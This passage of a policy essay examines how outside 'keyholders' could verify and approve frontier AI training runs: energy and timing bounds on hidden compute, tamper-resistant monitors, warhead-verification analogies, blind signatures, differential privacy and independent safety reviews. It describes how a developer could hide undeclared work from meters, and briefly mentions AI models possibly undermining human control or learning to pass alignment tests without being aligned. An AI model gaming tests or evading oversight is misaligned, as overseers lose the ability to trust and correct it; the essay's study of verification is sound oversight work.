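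This check is difficult because the energy used per operation varies. On the Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, it varied by a factor of two. The same reading can therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. A checker must accept any reading that honest work could produce, so a cheat can do unreported work undetected if the reading stays within that range.

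Let $h$ be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, and $\beta$ the most hidden work that the readings can't exclude, also as a share of capacity. Then

$$\beta = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + b,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right]$$

The first expression is the limit set by energy. A declared operation uses between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$ of energy, a hidden one uses at least $r_{\text{hidden}}$, and $b$ allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't calculating. The second expression is the limit set by time, since hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Hidden work can run $\gamma$ times as fast if it uses a less precise number format.

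Kimpson and colleagues found that declared 16-bit work used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation and hidden 8-bit work used 0.51. With $b$ at about 0.26 and $\gamma$ at 2, the worst case is a $\beta$ of 1.16, which occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. $\beta$ can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the slower 16-bit operations.

This worst case combines several extremes that perhaps no real program could combine, and the hidden operations that used the least energy only multiplied zeros. But in a test, Kimpson and colleagues made an honest run and a cheating run use the same energy, although the cheating run did hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

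The table shows how the limit falls as the checker learns or assumes more. Each row adds to what the checker knows or assumes in the row above. The study covers single chips, so the last column is only an illustration. It applies each share to the $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that the example cluster could do in 58 days at full speed.

| What the checker knows or assumes | Largest hidden share | In the example cluster |
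|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | $2.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | $8.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the real language-model calculations in the study | 0.071 | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power was never at its lowest | 0.059 | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

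The hidden work would be too small for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP only in the second row and below. The second row requires the checker to know the chip's clock speed, because the energy the work uses depends on it. Nobody can yet meet that condition, since a power meter doesn't measure clock speed. If the checker doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might be able to pick up the clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues leave that for future work.

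The third row depends on a guess about what a cheater would want to run, based on two versions of one layer of one language model. Kimpson and colleagues also consider the case where the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, which lowers the first figure to 0.66. They find this assumption reasonable because the A100's 8-bit format is unsuitable for training large models. It is less reasonable for the H100, whose 8-bit format developers do use for training.

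Kimpson and colleagues also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter. An outside meter would add uncertainty because it also picks up cooling and losses in the power supply. They don't give a limit for many chips sharing one supply.

A checker with only the meter learns how much energy each machine used and which number format the developer declared. A separate inspector could easily keep both facts from the keyholders, but the facts rule out very little. Tighter limits require re-running the declared work, which requires access to code and data. Kimpson's supply-current test is useful alongside these checks because it detected undeclared kinds of work within seconds, though an alarm did not show how much undeclared work there was.

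### Employees who would notice

People inside the company are better placed than any keyholder to notice an odd pattern, because they know what is normal. Many people work on a large model. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the checker controls. Because all of these staff go, the developer can't tell which of them has reported something. At the office, employees could read the developer's declarations and say whether the declarations match what they know.

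The two sides would agree in advance on the questions, so the checker should learn little beyond whether the declarations fit. A neutral body could run the office and pass on only its conclusions. A developer might still restrict a hidden run to a small, loyal team, which will become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### The double trust problem

All of these checks except the interviews depend on equipment that both sides must trust. A developer that builds the equipment could make it give false results, and keyholders who build it could hide a transmitter in it that leaks the developer's data. Letting both sides inspect the equipment only partly solves this, because whoever handles it last can alter it after the other side has approved it.

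Trusted execution environments are meant to satisfy both the developer and the checker, but researchers with physical access have repeatedly forged their attestations. For sensors and network monitors, Baker and colleagues recommend simple, public designs that are the same for every party. Each side could scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The developer could also keep the devices off the internet, and the checker could put them in enclosures that would reveal tampering.

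Arms-control inspectors face the same problem. To confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads and not dummies, they have to test the objects, but a warhead's design is one of a state's most closely guarded secrets. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, say this problem has troubled arms control for more than five decades. Past treaties largely avoided it by counting missiles and bombers instead.

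The usual proposal is an information barrier, an automated instrument that measures the object, analyses the secret data internally and displays only whether the object is valid. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, note that one side could tamper with the electronics and the other could use them to snoop, and that a version both sides trust has proved difficult to build. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, add that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex. A secure chip that reads a developer's usage record and outputs "less than $L$" is effectively an information barrier.

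### A warhead test that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way around this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their test never measures the secret, so it has no secret measurements to protect.

The inspector fires neutrons through an object at a row of detectors. Dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts alone would form a picture of the inside and reveal the design. To prevent this, the country that owns the warheads privately loads each detector with a starting count before the test. It chooses these counts so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same agreed total, which is the number a detector starting from zero would record with no object in the way. The figures in this table are invented.

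| Detector | Starting count | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 550 | 650 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,200 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead these are all about 1,200, which the inspector knew beforehand. Real counts vary randomly by about the square root of the total, here 35, so the fake's extra 100 stands out. The variation reveals nothing about a genuine warhead either, because the starting count and the added count each follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for random independent events, and so does their sum, with a mean of 1,200. The inspector could have produced equivalent data with a random number generator.

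The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead known to be genuine, and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. If the owner has prepared one set for the fake and one for the real warhead, there is a 50% chance of a mismatch in each round. After five rounds, the owner would escape detection one time in 32. Slides by Glaser (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

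A cheating owner also risks revealing its secrets, because a mismatched total contains information about the objects. The detectors have no electronics to tamper with. They contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and both sides can count the bubbles afterwards.

Philippe and colleagues built a version of the test and tried it on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal cover. When the pattern matched the reference, the totals were flat apart from the expected random variation. The test clearly exposed three altered patterns, including one with a single steel cube missing. It was less decisive when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because chance alone would produce the measured difference about 1.3% of the time. More neutrons or repeated tests would settle such cases.

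Other researchers have used slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* simulated such a test on a hollow sphere and estimated that a measurement could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) then reported an experiment on a design in which the owner places a secret filter behind the object and the inspector can measure only the two together. The experiment tested whether this design detects fakes, but it did not include the additional measurements needed to test the design's secrecy. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* concluded that nobody had yet fully worked out an optimal procedure.

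### Where the comparison with compute fails

The neutron test compares an object with a reference. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference warhead from a missile of the inspector's choice, since a country is unlikely to arm its working missiles with dummies. Compute has no such reference, because every large training run is different and keyholders aren't asking whether a new run is identical to an approved one.

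An inspector can also test the same warhead again, from another angle or with neutrons of another energy. Only records remain of a finished computation, so somebody has to capture the evidence while the chips are working. Compute is easier to check in one respect, though. A developer can commit to a digital record by hashing it, which isn't possible with a warhead, and can repeat part of the work later.

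The most serious difference is that hidden chips undermine an approval scheme more than hidden warheads undermine a disarmament treaty. The warhead test can't detect warheads that a country keeps elsewhere, but a treaty that dismantles 1,000 genuine warheads has still achieved something. An approval scheme achieves very little if the run that matters takes place on chips the keyholders don't know about.

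### Checking without a shared trusted chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a similar idea for data centres, where neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Each side would bring its own computers and compare the results. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, and nobody has built the whole system.

Devices on the network cables hash the data passing between machines, and the checker later picks some of the hashes at random, as in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan for proving a sample of training steps. The developer keeps the data and must feed the part that matches those hashes into a sealed room with no outside connection, where computers from both sides repeat the work. Only an answer in a format agreed in advance leaves the room.

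If the developer's computer gives a false result, cross-checking exposes it because the checker's result will differ. Cross-checking also lets the developer detect secrets hidden in the hashes sent by the checker's network device, because the developer receives a copy of everything the device sends and can recalculate the hashes. The parts that control where data can go are simple enough for both sides to inspect. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally below 1%.

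Cankaya also argues that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, would not be enough to expose hidden development, and that the devices should capture enough evidence to identify every job. The report could still be a single yes or no, because the evidence stays in the developer's building. But a scheme that discloses very little to the keyholders may need a great deal of monitoring equipment.

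A mismatch between the two computers does not prove fraud. A cosmic ray or a software bug can change a hash, and with millions of jobs to screen each day, even rare errors would cause regular alarms. The agreement would soon collapse if keyholders treated every alarm as a violation, but if they routinely accepted excuses, a cheat could use the same excuses. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate first and agree on steps for investigating an alarm, each of which reveals a little more information. A developer would therefore have to decide in advance how much it was willing to disclose to show that it had not cheated.

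The design covers only data centres that the checker knows about. A commenter on its forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that the two sides would still need a chip-tracking method that both trust. The reply accepted this and called the problem more political than technical, and outside the scope of the paper. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Like inspectors of flexHEG hardware, the trackers would have to know where the developer's chips are but would not need to see any code.

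## What the approval request and the answers give away

Keyholders learn something from each answer, even if they know about every chip and the developer's proofs are perfect. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except "what the claim itself reveals" (*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, 2026). In an approval scheme, the claim can reveal a lot, and its date can reveal more.

Keyholders can see which developer is requesting approval, so they learn about its frontier run before it starts. If a developer sends no request, they know it isn't about to start one, and a rival with a key can be fairly sure that no new model of that size will appear from that developer for at least the length of a training run, which is about two months on the example cluster.

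Keyholders learn more from later messages. If licences expire every two weeks, they can date the end of the run to within two weeks, because the developer stops renewing when it ends. If they refuse a run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the developer asks for $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ a week later, they also learn that the developer still considers a run of half the size worth doing.

The chips may also send requests. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways for flexHEG's guarantee processors to set up encrypted links before a run. In the first, each processor requests permission from an outside authority to send data to a list of other chips, so the authority learns which chips are taking part and when they start. In the second, each processor looks up the other chips' keys in a table stored on site, so no message has to leave the building. Petrie and Aarne think the first method could provide useful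 transparency between countries, but it would reveal the chip count that a signed total hides.

### Answers at several limits

Suppose keyholders ask whether a run exceeds $10^{26}$, $3 \times 10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP. For the example run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the answers are yes, no and no, so keyholders learn that its compute is between $1 \times 10^{26}$ and $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If the run follows the Chinchilla ratio, the model has 0.9 to 1.6 trillion parameters.

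Keyholders who can choose each question after hearing the last answer can narrow the range much further. They would ask about a limit near the middle of the range, $1.7 \times 10^{26}$, and then about the middle of the part that remained. Five such questions would narrow the range from a factor of three to about 3.5%. Five keyholders who each asked about a different limit and compared answers could narrow it to about 20%, even if each had only one question.

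The developer can't protect this information by declining to answer. If it proves that a run is below $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP but won't prove that it is below $2 \times 10^{26}$, keyholders will conclude that the run is between the two. The rules therefore have to set the same short list of limits for every developer. Keyholders then can't ask a more precise question, even when they have a good reason to.

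### Totals reported every week

A running total reveals more than its size. If the developer reports $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP one week and $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ the next, the cluster's speed is

$$\frac{2.1 \times 10^{25} - 0.9 \times 10^{25}}{604{,}800\ \text{seconds}} \approx 2 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

A reader who assumes the cluster uses H100s at 40% utilisation can calculate that it has 50,000 chips. At this speed, the first $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP took about five days, which gives the start date. If the licence permits $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the run will reach that limit just over eight weeks after the second report. A third total of $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ instead of $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ would show that the cluster had lost nearly five days to some problem.

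Replacing the totals with yes-or-no answers still lets keyholders estimate the run's speed, even if the proofs behind the answers are perfect. Suppose the developer starts the run on a reporting date and states each week whether it has passed $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP. The first answer changes to yes in week 3 and the second in week 9. The $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP between the two limits therefore took between five and seven weeks, so the speed was between $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ and $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. To prevent this, the developer would have to report less often, ideally only once, after the run.

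### Fixed dates and dummy requests

If every developer has to file reports on the same four days each year, whether or not it has trained anything, the arrival of a report reveals nothing. The reports also have to look alike, so a developer with no runs must send a file as long as everybody else's. This works well for reports on past runs and has few drawbacks apart from the delay in discovering a breach.

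Fixed dates are more expensive for approvals. A developer ready to start at a random moment would wait 45 days on average for the next quarterly date. Leaving its 50,000 chips idle for that time would cost about $300 million at the rental price used earlier. Monthly dates would cut this to about $100 million. In practice the developer would plan around the dates or give the chips other work, but keyholders would still learn that it intended to start a run soon after a particular date.

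Dummy requests could hide whether a developer is about to start a training run. If a developer starts one frontier run a year but applies every quarter, a keyholder who sees a request knows only that it has a 25% chance of being real, which the keyholder would have guessed without it. This works only if the developer applies every quarter. If it sent dummies in only half of its idle quarters, a request would be real 40% of the time, and a quarter without a request would still reveal that no run was coming.

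Dummy requests waste the keyholders' time, because they offer no protection if the keyholders can recognise them without a review. The developer would have to invent plausible runs and answer questions about them, which a law against false statements to regulators might forbid. Each approved dummy also leaves the developer with a valid licence for a run that it said it wanted.

### Allowances approved in advance

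Keyholders could approve an allowance in advance, for example three runs of up to $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP each in the next 12 months. The developer would then start each run without asking again. Keyholders would learn roughly how much training the developer plans, but not when it trains or whether it uses the whole allowance.

In exchange, the keyholders would have to decide before the runs were planned, so they would be approving the developer rather than the run. If they discovered in March that a common training method was dangerous, the developer could still hold valid licences until December. A shorter allowance limits this risk but requires more frequent requests, while a more generous one hides more of the developer's compute usage but gives the keyholders less control.

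Existing designs for chip licences could carry such an allowance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a small signed file that names one chip, has a serial number, and permits a certain amount of use. Its example allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles. At roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, an H100 would use that up in about a week, so each chip would need nine such licences for a 58-day run. If the regulator issued all nine at once, nothing would have to leave the data centre during the run. Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing in new licences through a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction.

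A developer could also save its licences and carry on training after keyholders had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie calls this stockpiling and suggests that regulators ask for a signed statement from each chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more. But those statements would reveal part of the usage record, because they would show how fast the developer was using its chips.

Petrie's later design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), puts thousands of security blocks on each chip. In this design, the allowance instead starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and the blocks' random numbers make a stored licence useless after a restart. Sending out these numbers takes about 10 kilobytes of data, which Petrie concedes may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. A keyholder who received the numbers from each chip could count the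 chips and notice every restart. The one-way diode would not work here, because data must travel both ways.

Both designs count everything a chip does. Every chip would need a licence at all times, including chips that serve customers, so an ordinary request wouldn't reveal a frontier run, and a licence couldn't show that keyholders had approved a frontier run. Petrie leaves licences for particular workloads to future work, along with extending the later design to approval by several parties.

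### Signatures on a run the keyholder can't see

With a blind signature, a keyholder signs a message without being able to read it or recognise it later. The cryptographer David Chaum invented the method for digital cash, in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983). He compared it to a customer putting a slip of paper in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside, the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip, and the customer later throws the envelope away.

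The classic version uses RSA, a widely used signature method. *Novel Blockchain-based Protocols for Electronic Voting and Auctions* (2025) describes how a bank would use it. In an approval scheme, the keyholder would publish two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keep a third, $d$, secret. All results are remainders after division by $N$, and the keyholder chooses the three numbers so that raising a number to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$ gives back the original number.

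1. The developer hashes the run's description to get $h$, picks a secret random number $r$ and sends $h \times r^e$.
2. The keyholder raises this to the power $d$ and returns the result, $h^d \times r$.
3. The developer divides by $r$, which leaves $h^d$, an ordinary signature on $h$.

Take $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, with $h = 5$ and $r = 2$. The developer sends $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which leaves a remainder of 7. The keyholder calculates $7^7$, which leaves 28, and the developer divides by 2 to get 14. Any chip can check this signature, because $14^3 = 2{,}744$ leaves a remainder of 5. The keyholder has seen only 7 and 28. With a different $r$, nearly any other hash would also have produced 7, so the keyholder can't connect the 7 to this run. (In real use, $N$ has more than 600 digits.)

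The ordinary licence described at the start already contains only a hash of the description. *Privacy Friendly E-Ticketing For Public Transport* (2021) explains why this is weaker than a blind signature. Signing a hash hides the message, but the signer can recognise the hash later. Blind signatures usually also provide unlinkability, so a keyholder who later found a licence on a chip couldn't tell when it had signed it or for whom.

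Keyholders would presumably refuse to sign a request if they could see none of its contents. In a partially blind signature, the two sides agree on part of the message and the rest stays hidden from the signer. *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (2024) mentions expiry dates as a typical agreed part. A keyholder could sign a licence with the visible terms "one run, at most $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, valid until 31 December" while the hash of the run stays hidden. Every developer would need the same visible terms, since an unusual limit or date would identify the licence.

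The chips might have to accept these signatures for many years, and a large quantum computer could forge RSA signatures. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (Bhardwaj, 2025) reviews replacements based on lattice problems, a type of mathematical problem that researchers expect to be hard for such computers to solve.

A blind signature doesn't hide the request itself. The keyholder usually needs to know which developer is asking, to check that it is entitled to a licence. The method hides the timing of training runs only if developers collect signatures well before they need them, which again amounts to an allowance approved in advance.

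### Credits with a hidden balance

An anonymous credential is a signed token whose owner can prove that it is valid without revealing which token it is. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), a draft internet standard by two Google researchers, describes one that holds a balance. A service issues credits to a client. To spend some, the client reveals a random serial number, which prevents it from using the same token twice, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the balance is large enough. The service then blindly signs a new token for the remaining balance.

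If one credit stood for $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer could receive 500 credits in January and spend 120 on the example run. The keyholder would see that somebody had spent 120 credits, but not who had spent them or that 380 were left. The proof would be 1,600 bytes. Only the issuer can check these tokens, so the chips would also need an ordinary licence, which the keyholder could provide in exchange for the credits.

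Schlesinger and Katz state that their tokens don't hide the amount spent or the time from the issuer, and that an internet address can identify the client. Bands like those for licence limits would hide the exact amount, but if the issuer charged 200 credits for every run in the example's band, the developer would lose 80 credits each time. Random delays would obscure the time, but a developer that had to start by a certain date would need to spend its credits early.

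To hide its address, the developer could use a relay of the kind Chaum described in an earlier paper, *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*. The relay collects messages and sends them on in batches in a different order. It hides who is writing to whom without requiring an authority that everyone trusts.

Nobody appears to have proposed blind signatures, anonymous credentials or differential privacy for approving training runs, so their use there is untested. Most experience with blind signatures comes from digital cash and electronic voting, which have many users and where a single coin or vote matters little.

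### Noise in repeated reports

Differential privacy protects statistics by adding a random error to them. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, give the usual definition. For any possible report and any one entry in the data,

$$\Pr[\text{report with the entry}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[\text{report without it}]$$

and the same must hold the other way round. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. At $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, one of the values that Dwork and colleagues mention, no report may be more than three times as likely with the entry as without it. The typical size of the error is $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one entry can change the answer.

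The amount of noise needed depends on what counts as an entry. If an entry is one chip's work in one minute, the noise is less than a billionth of the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold, so the total stays accurate but reveals the run. To hide a whole run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the typical error has to be about $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The run would then appear below the threshold 42% of the time, and a developer that had trained nothing would appear above it 20% of the time.

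No better way of adding noise can fix this. To catch 99% of such runs with false alarms for only 1% of idle developers, keyholders need an alarm that is 99 times as likely with the run as without it, but the privacy guarantee allows it to be at most three times as likely. Noise can hide one company's entry in a statistic without spoiling the result because the entry hardly affects it, whereas keyholders checking a hard limit want to know about that single entry.

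Repeated reports make the problem worse. If each weekly report allows a factor of three, two allow a factor of nine and a year of them allows $3^{52}$, which is no protection. Dwork and colleagues reduce this loss of protection by reusing the same noise over blocks of time of different lengths instead of drawing new noise for every report. The error then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of reports. But this method hides only single events. They also found that no reasonably accurate method can hide a participant's entire history in a figure that often rises by a large amount, as a frontier developer's running total would.

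*Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studies an alarm much like the one keyholders want. The alarm must stay silent while a running count is below half of a threshold and go off by the time the count reaches the threshold. The paper proves that, even with this leeway, no strongly private method can be 99% reliable if the threshold is small compared with the logarithm of the number of reports.

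*Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) describes privacy protection that weakens as events get older. This would suit a start date, which matters less to a rival a year later, but keyholders have to enforce the threshold while the information is still recent.

### When only four developers can train at this scale

Blind signatures and anonymous credits hide a developer among others who might have sent the same message. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, calls this group an anonymity set in *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023). The set may contain millions of users for a website, but it might contain only three or four developers for large AI training runs.

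With four developers, a keyholder who sees an anonymous request has a one in four chance of guessing the sender, or one in three if the keyholder is one of the four. If one of the other three has just released a model and another is known to be rebuilding its data centre, only one plausible sender is left. The amount paid can also rule out developers, because keyholders know how many credits they issued to each one. A payment of 400 credits can't come from a developer that received 300. Learning that one of its three competitors is about to start a frontier run is useful to a rival even if it can't tell which one.

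Batches are often too small to help. If each of the four developers starts one run a year at a random time and applies on the next quarterly date, a developer's request will be the only one in its batch 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). Making all four apply every quarter solves this, but only if keyholders can't tell real requests from dummy ones. With blind signatures, each developer could collect one signature a quarter and not use the ones it didn't need. An expiry date in the visible part of the licence would stop developers from saving up unused signatures.

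Adding noise works no better than pooling totals, because the group is so small. If keyholders published only the number of frontier runs that the four had done in a year, with enough noise to hide any single run at $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the rounded figure would be wrong 58% of the time. The same noise would barely affect a count of 10,000 companies that use AI.

Fixed dates and standing allowances work even for a single developer, because they don't depend on there being others. Suppose all four developers have to apply every January for the same allowance, five runs of up to $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP each, and state at the end of the year whether they stayed within it. Keyholders would receive four identical requests and, if all four developers stayed within the allowance, four identical answers. They couldn't tell from these who had trained a model or when, but they would have permitted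 up to 20 frontier runs without seeing a description of any of them.

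## How much keyholders must know to decide well

Keyholders need only one bit to check that a run stayed under the threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, as long as they trust the readings and know that no chips are missing. To approve a run above it, they must judge whether a developer should build a particular model, and the FLOP count is only what prompts that decision. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that they use training compute as a proxy. They suggest that, ideally, an international body might approve a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. They find that goal hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood.

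### The argument that secrecy makes approval a formality

A critic of confidential approval could argue as follows.

1. Keyholders can consent to a run only if they know what they are consenting to.
2. Hiding the developer's data prevents them from knowing this.
3. Their approval is therefore a formality.

The first premise holds only for facts that bear on the decision. A patient can consent to an operation without seeing the hospital's electricity bills, but not without hearing about the risks. Keyholders, though, decide for other people, so a medicines regulator may be a closer comparison. Regulators see a company's trial data and manufacturing process, and keep the trade secrets from the public. That precedent favours showing keyholders nearly everything, but some keyholders, unlike a medicines regulator, might compete with the developer or represent a hostile country.

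The second premise is weak when applied to usage data. Chip counts and dates don't show whether a model will deceive its users or whether thieves could steal it. But a run ten times over the threshold probably deserves more scrutiny than one just above it, and the share of reinforcement learning may matter too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety, after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. A keyholder with the same worry would want to know how much reinforcement learning a run involves, which chip readings can reveal but a signed total hides.

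Approval is a formality if keyholders would sign as readily for a dangerous run as for a safe one. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are for dangerous runs. If keyholders see only a blind signature request with standard terms, they can't tell the requests apart, and 5% of the runs they approve will be dangerous. Now suppose a safety review flags 80% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. If keyholders refuse every flagged request, they approve about 86 runs, one of which (1.2%) is dangerous. They also refuse nine or ten safe runs. Approval then reduces the share of dangerous runs, even if no keyholder has seen a chip count.

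Those detection rates are invented and probably generous. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. If a review flags safe and dangerous runs equally often, it doesn't help keyholders tell them apart, however much data they see.

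### Who learns what

Most replies to the argument give keyholders some information and withhold the rest. In 2020, Andrew Trask and colleagues proposed a framework for such arrangements, called structured transparency. It separates five properties:

- input privacy: someone can use data in a calculation without seeing the data;
- output privacy: the recipient can't work back from the result to the data;
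- input verification: the recipient can check that the data are genuine;
- output verification: the recipient can check that the calculation is correct;
- flow governance: nobody can change who receives what without the consent of the agreed parties.

A range proof on signed readings provides input privacy and output verification. The meters' signatures help with input verification. The short, fixed list of limits from the previous section protects output privacy. Flow governance depends on who can update the software and the rules.

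Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends structured transparency for checks between the two countries. The parties would agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and would withhold model weights, training data, customer data and unrelated infrastructure details. Amodo develops verification systems, so it has an interest in the idea. Structured transparency works well for checking the threshold, but it is harder to apply to safety because somebody has to choose the claims before anyone knows which ones matter.

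The table compares four arrangements for approving a run above the threshold.

| Arrangement | What keyholders learn | Who else sees the details | What keyholders take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety file without usage data | Purpose, security, planned tests and results from earlier models | Nobody outside the developer | That the file is true and complete |
| Human reviewer in a controlled room | A conclusion, with any reasons the developer clears | The reviewer | The reviewer's judgement and independence |
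| AI inspector | An answer in an agreed format | No person outside the developer | The AI model, its instructions and the machine it runs on |
| File divided among keyholders | Each learns its own part | The other keyholders, each a part | The other keyholders' reading of their parts |

### Safety evidence without usage data

A safety file could describe what the model is for, how the developer protects the weights, which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what result would make it stop. There is no model to test before training, so the results in the file have to come from earlier models. Keyholders could make up for this by approving a run in stages. They might license the first $10^{26}$ FLOP of the example run, and the last $2 \times 10^{25}$ only after tests on the partly trained model. But this would reveal to them when the developer reached that point, about 58 days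 after the start.

Recent experience contradicts this arrangement's assumption that safety evidence and trade secrets are separate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the report, the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Keyholders trying to assess the risk would need the same information that a rival with a key would want.

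The developer also controls which questions get an answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot earlier in the year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other non-public information. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, recalls that every question to the companies had to have an obvious link to the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, for example, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. A keyholder who relies on a standard form would also risk missing dangers that nobody had foreseen.

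### Reviewers who see more than they can report

Petrie and colleagues suggest that when chips can't check a claim automatically, a representative of the verifier could look at the data in a controlled room. The representative would leave with only what they could remember, and the developer would watch to make sure they didn't extract more than they needed. This would keep 25 billion readings confidential, but not a chip count or an end date, which anyone can memorise. The representative therefore needs to either have no use for the numbers or accept restrictions on later work.

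Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

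Two METR reviews from that autumn show why the terms of a review matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms and read only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The other team had much deeper access, but redactions removed most of its best evidence from the published version. It did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Keyholders should insist on at least that right, because otherwise they can't tell a conclusion backed by strong hidden evidence from one backed by none.

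A yes-or-no answer would also leave out much of what a good reviewer finds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A keyholder told only that the risk was low would not have learned this. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Reviewers could convey some of this without revealing secrets by reporting how confident they are, what would change their minds and whether any of them disagree.

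Cotra objects that outsiders can't judge an investigation from its conclusion alone, even a detailed one. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell whether they did good work, and a company can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. In an approval scheme, a second team of reviewers could examine the same evidence in the same room. That would expose careless work, but not a mistaken method that both teams shared, and each extra reviewer would increase the risk of a leak.

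### AI inspectors

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the representative could one day be an AI agent, which could read far more of the record than a person could. The developer could check everything the agent sent out and then wipe its memory.

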